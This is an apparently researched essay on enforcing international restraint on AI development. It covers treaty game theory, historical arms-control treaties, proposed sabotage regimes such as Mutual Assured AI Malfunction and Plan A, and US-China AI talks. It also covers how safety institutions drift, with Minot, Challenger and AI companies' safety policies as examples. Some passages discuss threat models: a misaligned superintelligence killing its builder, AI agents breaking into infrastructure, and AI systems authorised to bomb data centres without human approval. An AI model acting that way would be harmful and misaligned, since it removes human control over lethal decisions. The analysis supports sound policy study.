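In *A Theory of Self-enforcing Agreements* (1980), the economist Lester Telser studied agreements that no outsider enforces. If one party cheats, the other's only remedy is to end the relationship, so each party stays only while it expects to do better by staying than by leaving. Such agreements have trouble when they have a known final date. On the last day, nobody has future benefits to lose, so nobody has a reason to comply. That leaves little reason to comply on the day before, and so on back to the start.

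Let g be what a party gains in the year it cheats, L what it loses in each later year once cooperation has collapsed, and d the weight it gives to next year's payoffs compared with this year's. The agreement holds if

g ≤ L × d/(1 − d),

where d/(1 − d) is the sum d + d² + d³ + …, the weight of all the later years together.

Suppose each of two countries gets 3 a year while both comply, 1 a year after the deal collapses, and 5 in any year when it cheats and the other complies. Then the one-year gain from cheating, g, and the yearly loss after collapse, L, are both 2. If a payoff next year counts 0.9 times as much as one this year (d = 0.9), a country that cheats gains 2 now and loses 18 in discounted future payoffs, so the agreement holds by a wide margin.

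That assumes the other side finds out within a year. If cheating stays hidden for k years, the cheat gains the extra 2 in each of them, and the agreement holds only if d^k is at least a half. With d at 0.9, the parties have six years to discover a violation. They have less time if they expect the deal to fail, because future cooperation then counts for less. Friedman reports a 48% chance that Plan A collapses within ten years, or about 6% a year, which would lower d to 0.84 and leave only four years. Doubts about a treaty therefore make cheating more attractive and the treaty more likely to fail.

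AI strains the model further, because a successful cheat might never be punished. Suppose a secret breakout that succeeds is worth 10 a year for good, or 100 in total. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, and a cheat caught in time gets 10. Cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of catching it in time is at least 78%. In Gan's example 32% was enough, but there a successful breakout was worth only 28% more than the pause.

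The advantage a government hopes to gain by cheating might also not exist. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, pointed out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. In the example above, a government that put the chance of this at 70% would expect to gain nothing from a breakout, even if it were certain never to be caught. Fear would then largely replace inspection as the deterrent. But the government most likely to cheat is the one that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and one such government is enough to break the settlement.

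### When power shifts

Payoffs change over time. If one of the two countries grew strong enough to expect 3.5 a year after a collapse, it would have no reason to keep complying for 3. The other could still save the deal by giving up part of its share, because together they get 6 a year from cooperation and only 4.5 after a collapse. A shift in power therefore need not end an agreement if the parties are willing to renegotiate.

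James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why renegotiation can fail. A rising state may promise to be moderate later, but once it is stronger it will want more, and nothing holds it to the promise. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it can still win. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power.

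For example, suppose two states share something worth 100 that yields 10 a year, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 50 to it. From next year its chance will be only 30%, and its rival will need to offer it only 20 to avoid a war. The most the rival can give it this year is the full yield of 10. If next year's value is discounted by 10%, peace is worth at most 10 + 0.9 × 20, or 28, so the declining state attacks, even though the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared. If its chance had fallen only to 55%, peace could have been worth 50.5, and the rival could have offered just enough to prevent the war.

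The speed of a shift in power threatens a settlement more than the size of the final imbalance. States have usually gained on one another over decades, through growth in population and industry, which leaves time to adjust the settlement's terms. A country whose AI systems began to improve their own successors might gain as much in months.

### Why more parties make it harder

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that when countries would gain a lot by cooperating to protect something they all share, a treaty that relies only on its members' self-interest tends to keep few of them.

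A simple version of his model has ten countries. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to each of them, and q units cost the country making them q²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit, so without a treaty each country gets 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each makes ten units and gets 50. But a country that leaves still benefits from the other nine, which now make nine units each, so it gets 81.5. Countries keep leaving until only three members remain, and the same would happen with a hundred countries.

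AI restraint is harder than this in one respect, because a single holdout with enough chips could undo everyone else's restraint. But only two countries now lead, and Gan counts the small number of players as an advantage. That advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper, and a treaty designed for two governments will need the consent of ten or twenty.

### Settlements with an enforcer

A dominant power can avoid much of this bargaining and so act faster than a vote or treaty conference could. It can start with the states that matter most, without waiting for the rest to agree. It may also be willing to take on enforcement alone, because it has the most to lose from disorder. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea, which depended on American troops, into giving up its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs.

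The weakness is that the settlement then depends entirely on the enforcer's strength and will. The enforcer must stay stronger than anyone it might have to stop, and each new leader must again be willing to bear the burden of enforcement. Its rivals must also believe that it can and will act, or it will have to carry out its threats.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry described an order whose rules bind strong states as well as weak ones. A state that has just won a great war knows its advantage will fade. It can use its power to take what it likes, or it can accept rules and give weaker states a say in decisions. If it accepts rules, weaker states resist less, and the resulting institutions may go on serving its interests after its power has declined. Ikenberry thought the United States did this after 1945, and that democracies can commit to such limits more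 credibly because outsiders can see how they make decisions.

This gives an AI leader a reason to bargain before its lead disappears. But the restraint is only as reliable as the leading state's politics, and a single president was able to take the United States out of the Iran deal. An enforcing body can also lose its sense of purpose, which is the subject of the next section.

### What happened to six treaties

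The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It had no inspectors and hardly needed them for battleships, which take years to build in large shipyards. It ended because it allowed members to withdraw. After Japan seized Manchuria, its navy no longer accepted an inferior ratio. The Japanese government gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. Britain and the United States had foreseen the danger but had no way to enforce the limits.

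The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has survived large-scale cheating. The Soviet Union, one of the states that formally administer the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under cover of a civilian drugs organisation. In 1979 a leak of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The treaty provided for no inspections, and its members could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Other states had stayed in the treaty because they saw little use for such weapons, and the United States had given up its own in 1969. An AI treaty could likewise survive without stopping a violator, and the result could be a catastrophe.

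The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has done best. It barred members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and a fund later paid the extra costs of poorer countries. In Barrett's model, the trade rules made staying out cost more than joining once enough countries had joined. Industry was also developing affordable substitutes. Someone still cheated. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012, and later work traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the exposure. Discovery took about six years, which was soon enough for a gas whose harm builds up over decades but would have been far too long for a breakout in AI.

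The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, relies on both self-interest and outside pressure. Most countries are safer without a bomb if their neighbours have none, and American and Soviet guarantees made it easier to go without. Inspectors check civilian nuclear material, and supplier states control exports of sensitive equipment. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb within about a decade, yet only nine have it now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty therefore slowed the spread a great deal but did not stop the states that most wanted a bomb and would accept the consequences. It also bound the strongest states less than Ikenberry's account calls for, since the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament and still have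 their weapons.

The INF treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them under inspection. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, had built up a large force of such missiles. The treaty failed because of cheating after inspections had stopped and the rise of a third power that its terms did not cover.

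New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but Donald Trump preferred to seek a new and better treaty. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia have since issued a much looser joint statement, which, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), mentions reducing nuclear risks alongside UN reform and energy supplies.

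The three of these treaties that limited great powers' main weapons lasted about 13, 31 and 15 years. Three endings in 59 treaty-years is a rate of about 5% a year, close to the 6% implied for Plan A. This is only a rough check, because the treaties are well-known cases and not a random sample. Rivals sign too few of these treaties for good statistics. Coe and Vaynman (2020), cited by Gan, argue that such treaties are rare because any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal things that threaten the inspected state's security.

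Researchers have more data on peace agreements. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) studied cease-fires in wars between states since 1946 and found that peace lasted longer when the terms included measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen's *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) found that cease-fires that outsiders had forced on the two sides were more likely to fail, and that strong terms did little to make up for this. By contrast, Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that negotiated peace in civil wars rarely held unless an outside power guaranteed the safety of both sides.

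The findings are more compatible than they seem, because an outsider can protect parties who want to stop fighting but fear being cheated, but has much more trouble preserving a settlement between parties who still expect to win. On this reading, a guarantor would help two governments that feared a race to superintelligence, but would do little to restrain one that expected to win it.

### Sabotage in place of a police force

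Hendrycks and colleagues propose a regime of preventive sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It doesn't require states to sign a treaty or trust each other's promises, because each state enforces it for its own protection. Sabotage could range from covert damage to a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to damage.

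The threat works only if a state can detect what the threat is meant to prevent. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a better training method may not visibly change a data center. A state that acts on suspicion may therefore attack a harmless project, but if it waits for certainty, it may act too late.

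Sabotage also gives its target a reason to hide. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 strike on its reactor with a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. A bombed AI developer might keep copies of its weights and rebuild underground. The saboteur would then have to keep succeeding against a better-hidden target for as long as the project's sponsors kept trying. Sabotage could delay a project by years, but it would not end the need for more sabotage.

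Under Plan A, the countries would agree to make sabotage easier by building their new data centres within each other's reach, in Mongolia or Canada. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. *Introducing Plan A* describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, one worth signing even if the other side is trying its hardest to cheat.

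Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, doubts that the threat would work. It calculates that the growth in computing during the pause would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times faster by 2033 and 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If detection took several days, it could come after the race was over, and a cheating country could use the delay to copy its model weights elsewhere, disable the shutdown mechanisms and send troops to guard its data centres.

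The hardest problem is that even a government that could strike in time might choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side avoids a strike that would lead to its own destruction. The same reasoning would stop a government from punishing a cheat under Plan A. If the Americans broke the deal, China could leave them alone and keep its own data centres, or destroy American data centres and lose its own in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and perhaps robot factories, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

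Suppose China has threatened to stop any American AI project that violates the deal, and its leader values his country's survival at 100 and the losses from carrying out the threat at 40. He would carry it out only if he thought the project had more than a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If he put the chance at 20%, he would let the project run, and an American president who knew this could cheat. The deal therefore depends on what future leaders believe about AI risk, and an election can bring in a leader with different beliefs.

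Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic, and it assumes that AI systems trustworthy enough to make that decision already exist.

The plan also has a commitment problem. By Forethought's account, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China before the deal but less than twice as much by 2040, and published research would bring China up to the frontier in methods too. If the deal collapsed without the promised destruction, China would be in a far stronger position to win the race that followed. China cannot bind itself not to use that position, so an American government might refuse the deal or leave early, as Powell's argument predicts. The promised destruction has to reassure both governments.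 Destroying the new data centres would protect the United States by restoring the original ten-to-one ratio, but China would lose its gains and so have less reason to carry out the destruction.

Other countries further complicate a settlement between the United States and China. Forethought notes that if Europe caught up, the United States could presumably destroy only some of its data centres and would have to trust China to destroy the others. Friedman adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the host countries have their own interests and would bargain for exemptions, money and security guarantees. Together they hold much of the chip supply chain, so nobody could simply ignore them. One criticism of the AI Futures Project's plans is that they cover in detail how the two powers could hold each other's computers hostage, but hardly cover how they would make decisions together.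 Without a way to make joint decisions, an agreement could not adapt to new conditions and would depend more and more on its threats.

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he might have put serious domestic regulation first, since a government that has adopted good rules at home is more likely to reach a deal with China. Domestic regulation would also help with the commitment problem, because rules with their own supporters and inspectors at home are harder for the next president to abandon than a promise to a foreign rival.

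### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The actual agreements between the two governments are much more modest. Their first AI dialogue was held in the United States in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report from 聯合新聞網. At the summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

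Such a channel is close to self-enforcing, because neither country gains by letting the other mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents breaking into sensitive infrastructure in one country while the other had no clear way to show that it had not ordered an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this scenario plausible. A reliable channel would also make a policy of sabotage less dangerous, since that policy depends on governments not misreading one another. But reporting an incident may mean admitting to a weakness or a secret project, so a government could stay silent about the cases that mattered most.

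The terms were still vague in the autumn. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. 玉渊谭天, an outlet of Chinese state television, expected in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks would define major risks and settle which events the governments must report, how quickly, and what would happen if they did not. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences.

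Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anybody would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Each country has its own reasons to keep commanders in charge, which may be enough in peacetime. But in a war, when the promise would have to hold, the side that let machines decide faster might gain an advantage.

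Meanwhile, the competition continues. In the week of the summit, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, under the same framework as their trade talks, and Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The agreements the two governments have made so far are easy to keep because they don't require either side to slow down, but for the same reason they do almost nothing to solve the problem of enforcing restraint.

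## How institutions set up to prevent catastrophe drift and decay

Whether a settlement rests on self-interest or on a strong enforcer, some organisation has to do the daily work of inspecting, guarding and raising the alarm. That organisation can stop doing its job while keeping its name, budget and staff. This is harder to deal with than abolition, because others still rely on the organisation.

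### How a guardian stops guarding

One way these institutions decay is that following procedure replaces the original goal, as the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1940. Officials first follow rules because the rules serve a purpose, but they advance in their careers by obeying the rules whether or not the rules still serve it. An inspector can then complete every form and miss a hazard that no form covers.

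A regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. It depends on companies for information, its staff may hope to work for them, and the companies care far more about each ruling than the public does. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission later concluded that the operators had captured their regulators. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to capture, since few people outside the companies understand the leading models.

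Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a subtler route, the normalisation of deviance. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. When engineers found scorched rings after early flights, they studied the damage and judged it acceptable. Each safe return supported that judgement, so they came to compare new damage with earlier flights instead of with the design. In January 1986 the manufacturer's engineers advised against launching in unusual cold. NASA managers objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed rules that had come to permit the danger. NASA reformed, but in 2003 it lost Columbia after years of accepting that pieces of foam struck the shuttle during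 launch.

Commercial or political pressure makes this drift and decay worse. An institution set up to prevent catastrophe spends money now on something that probably won't happen this year, so it tends to lose budget arguments, especially once the public stops worrying. Staff turnover also weakens these institutions, but less noticeably. Newcomers who didn't live through the accident that prompted a rule see the rule as needless fuss, and dropping it usually does no visible harm for years.

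### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 an American B-52 bomber carried twelve cruise missiles from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The Air Force meant to remove the nuclear warheads first, but six missiles still had them. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) reconstructed what went wrong.

Staff at Minot had replaced one of the two planned racks of missiles with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' work sheets, so the crews collected a rack that nobody had prepared. The crew that opened the store, the towing crew, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew should all have caught the mistake, but none of them checked properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), the bomber landed at about 11:30 in the morning and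 the unloading team at Barksdale arrived at about 8:30 in the evening. That team followed the procedure and found the warheads.

The shortcuts had developed over years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work in the store, but crews had begun hitching up the trailer during the check to save time. Staff had once marked a harmless rack with placards on several sides and orange cones around it. By 2007 they used one sheet of paper placed somewhere on the rack. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed handover of serial numbers for bomber weapons, although it still required one for land-based missiles. Some airmen thought the word "verify" on their checklists didn't require them to look. Inspectors had missed these changes, and some of their inspections required a unit to ready only one aircraft.

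The Defense Science Board also listed eight changes that had weakened attention to nuclear weapons. One was the Air Force's decision in 1992 to abolish Strategic Air Command, which ran its long-range nuclear forces, and divide those forces among three commands. The board remarked that there were good reasons for most of the changes, but their combined effect was harmful. Official panels had warned of the decline since 1995, with little lasting response.

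The *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008), from a second inquiry led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, found that the Air Force had cut nuclear training almost to nothing. Junior officers who started in land-based missiles spent the rest of their careers in space work, so few senior officers knew the nuclear mission well, and no senior leader "owned" it. The Air Force had also mistakenly sent missile parts to Taiwan, which had asked for helicopter batteries, according to Government Executive's *Panel recommends major changes to Air Force structure* (2008). Defence Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the service's civilian and military heads in June 2008, saying their focus "has drifted".

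The investigators had their own interests. Kristensen's *The Minot Investigations* criticizes Schlesinger's second report for going beyond fixing problems and promoting new nuclear weapons. That is a reason to discount some of the calls for money and prestige, but not the account of the skipped checks. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) also found waning expertise, though it called nuclear safety and security "sound" overall.

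Reform brought a different failure. The Air Force put its missiles and nuclear bombers under a new command in 2009, and inspections multiplied. *Defense Science Board*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a later report in which the board found that satisfying inspectors could compete with readiness for the mission. In Europe, 80 or 90 inspectors might examine a unit of fewer than 150 people. *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit*, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reports that a review in April 2013 praised many improvements, yet the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot that same month. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that missile officers at another base had been cheating on proficiency tests, on which their commanders expected near-perfect scores. This resembles what Merton called the displacement of goals, in which following rules becomes an end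 in itself.

### How long organisations last

No one has good statistics on how often institutions set up to prevent catastrophe drift, but researchers have measured how long other organisations survive. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) used records of more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It measured a company's lifespan from when it first reported sales to when it stopped. Thousands were still reporting sales in 2009, and leaving them out makes lifespans look too short, so the researchers used survival analysis, which counts each survivor as having lived at least as long as it was observed. The estimated half-life was 7 years without the survivors and between 10.5 and 12 years with them. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age.

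Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these company deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%, so most of the companies didn't fail in the ordinary sense. But for an institution that guards against catastrophe, a merger may be as bad as bankruptcy. Strategic Air Command, for example, disappeared in a reorganisation, and its bombers went to a command that had mostly flown fighters.

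Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis to 324 states that existed before 1800. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The website Resilience reports similar results from a second collection of 291 societies. *Cliopatria*, a database of states from 3400 BC to 2024, includes nearly 700 large states that lasted at least fifty years. Even the largest typically lasted only a few centuries.

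Neither study found that an organisation's risk of ending falls steadily with age, as a permanent guardian would need, though Daepp and colleagues did see signs of more very old companies than a constant risk predicts. Both studies measure whether an organisation exists, which is a poor guide to whether it works. The Air Force's failures in 2007, for example, did not threaten its existence. Some duties, on the other hand, have outlived the state that created them, as when a new dynasty kept the old one's officials. The true rate of drift could therefore be higher or lower than either dataset suggests.

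### What back-ups add

An institution with a 1% chance of failing each year, a fairly optimistic figure, has about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

Back-ups can improve this greatly under the right conditions. The table gives the chance that at least one body is working throughout a century. In the last column, a shared cause, such as a budget cut or a war, disables every body at once in 0.2% of years, and each body's total yearly risk is still about 1%.

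| Number of bodies | Independent, never replaced | Independent, replaced within a year | Replaced within a year, some shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 60% | 99% | 81% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.99% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | practically 100% | 82% |

Two independent bodies give strong protection if somebody promptly replaces the one that fails. But somebody has to notice the failure, and the decline at Minot went on for more than a decade. If reviewers find and repair failures only once every ten years, the chance that they find both bodies broken at some point in the century rises from about 1% to 9%.

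Shared failures do more damage. In the last column, only a fifth of each body's risk is shared, yet a third, fourth or fifth body adds almost nothing because the shared cause sets a limit of about 82%. The four checks at Minot had the same weakness. If each crew independently missed such an error one time in a hundred, all four would miss it one time in a hundred million. But the crews all believed that the warheads were gone, and each could assume that somebody else had looked. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that failures are independent by having 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately and running a million tests on each version. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

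### The guardrails of two AI companies

AI companies have built safeguards into their own governance, and two of these have already changed a good deal. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit so that the need for profit would not steer its research. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and left the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board soon left. The board had full legal authority over the company but couldn't use it against the staff and investors the company depended on.

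In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control. It argued that developing advanced AI would take far more capital than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Critics, including former employees, replied that the limits were meant for exactly this situation. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have legal power over charities, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Under the arrangement completed in October 2025, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and owns about 26% of the shares. A safety committee can still halt a release, but the caps on profit were removed.

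Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds meant to trigger stronger safeguards had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't establish that it was high. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND called "currently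 not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The newer policy retains a narrower commitment. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a significant lead with a model able to automate AI research and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. If its rivals have all made such a case, it says it will also delay if necessary to match them. It now publishes regular risk reports and safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

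The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the 11 other companies with similar policies may weaken theirs. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they had never thought a pause likely. A footnote in the old policy already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent ones, and the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first, because the existing safeguards stayed in place and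 they preferred an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep.

Anthropic and its critics agree more than they seem to. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause would be self-defeating, then a voluntary pledge can't be a lasting settlement, because companies will drop it when keeping it hurts them. The OpenAI case also suggests that voluntary commitments aren't enough, since the nonprofit kept its formal control after officials with legal power over it became involved.

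An important difference from Minot is that Anthropic announced its change and published its reasons. The policy's change log also records smaller steps. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. In July 2026 it stopped guaranteeing most staff access to fully unredacted risk reports and instead promised access to at least 200 employees. Each step had a reason, as did most of the Air Force's. Other changes went in the opposite direction, such as one in April 2026 that gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews. Outsiders can read the log and judge the combined effect, which nobody could do for the shortcuts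 at Minot.

### Designs that resist drift

Under **sunset review**, an agency closes on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so they have to ask whether it still works. Texas has reviewed its agencies this way since 1977 and has abolished dozens. Many other American states adopted similar laws but later dropped them because the reviews cost a lot and closed few agencies. Closure by default is dangerous when an agency exists to prevent catastrophe. In July 2023 the federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorists lapsed because Congress did not renew it. Lawmakers could keep most of the benefit by making the review compulsory but letting the agency continue unless they vote to close it.

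**Outside audit** has the best experimental evidence. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Under Anthropic's policy, the company selects its outside reviewers, though the trust must approve them and they may have no financial interest in the company. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The Gujarat result suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the company would help more than adding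 inspections.

**Overlapping mandates** have a mixed record. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding guards can make each one less careful, because each expects the others to catch mistakes. Schlesinger's inquiry recommended putting the Air Force's nuclear forces under a single command. The Navy, which had kept its nuclear mission in one organisation, had held up better, with only "some fraying around the edges", according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009). It is probably best for one body to do the job and a separate one, with different staff and funding, to check it. The crew that finally found the warheads, for example, worked at a different base and had not used Minot's work sheets.

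**Warnings to distant generations** have to last the longest. In 1993 expert panels advised the American government on how to mark a nuclear waste store in New Mexico for 10,000 years. They proposed huge earthworks, menacing shapes and messages in several languages. The linguist Thomas Sebeok had earlier suggested an "atomic priesthood" that would pass on the warning through ritual and legend. Nobody can test such schemes, and a monument might attract curious people, as Egyptian tombs did.

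The closest evidence covers much shorter periods. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after a tsunami in 1933 carries a warning not to build below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. Other places on that coast also had old warning stones, but people built below them anyway. At Japan's Ise shrine, carpenters pass on their knowledge through practice instead of a message. They have rebuilt the shrine about every twenty years since 690, so each generation learns the work from the one before, although civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than a century. A guardian could do the same by regularly carrying out its emergency task in full. The Air Force had let such practice lapse before the Minot incident. Schlesinger's task force found that its nuclear exercises were infrequent and that few units took part.

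## How attention to a catastrophic risk fades

American bomber crews rarely practised their nuclear mission during years when few people in Washington thought about nuclear war. Those who guard against a catastrophe depend on outsiders for money and authority, which outsiders tend to supply in a rush after a disaster and withdraw once nothing seems to be happening. People who work in global health call this the cycle of panic and neglect.

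### From panic to neglect

A shock such as an epidemic makes a danger vivid, and legislators respond with emergency money. The money usually has an end date, because a one-off sum is easier to pass than a permanent one. New offices hire staff, fill warehouses and write plans. Several years pass without another disaster, and the staff have little to show for their work. When the money runs out, legislators have to choose between renewing it and paying for something voters can see, and they often let it lapse. Experienced people leave, stockpiles expire, and officials have to rebuild much of what was lost after the next shock.

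Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore gains more by spending on relief after a disaster than by preparing for one.

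The economist Anthony Downs described a similar rise and fall in public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), but he was less gloomy about how it ends. He argued that the agencies governments create at the height of public alarm usually outlive it, so a problem that has been through the cycle tends to get more attention afterwards than before.

### Why good protection looks unnecessary

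When protection works, the harm doesn't happen, so there is little evidence that anyone needed protecting. "The prevention paradox" now usually means this, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase to describe a different problem, in which a measure that helps a whole population may do little for any one person in it.

Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. But the small number of failures could not show whether the danger had been imaginary, because successful repairs would have had the same result.

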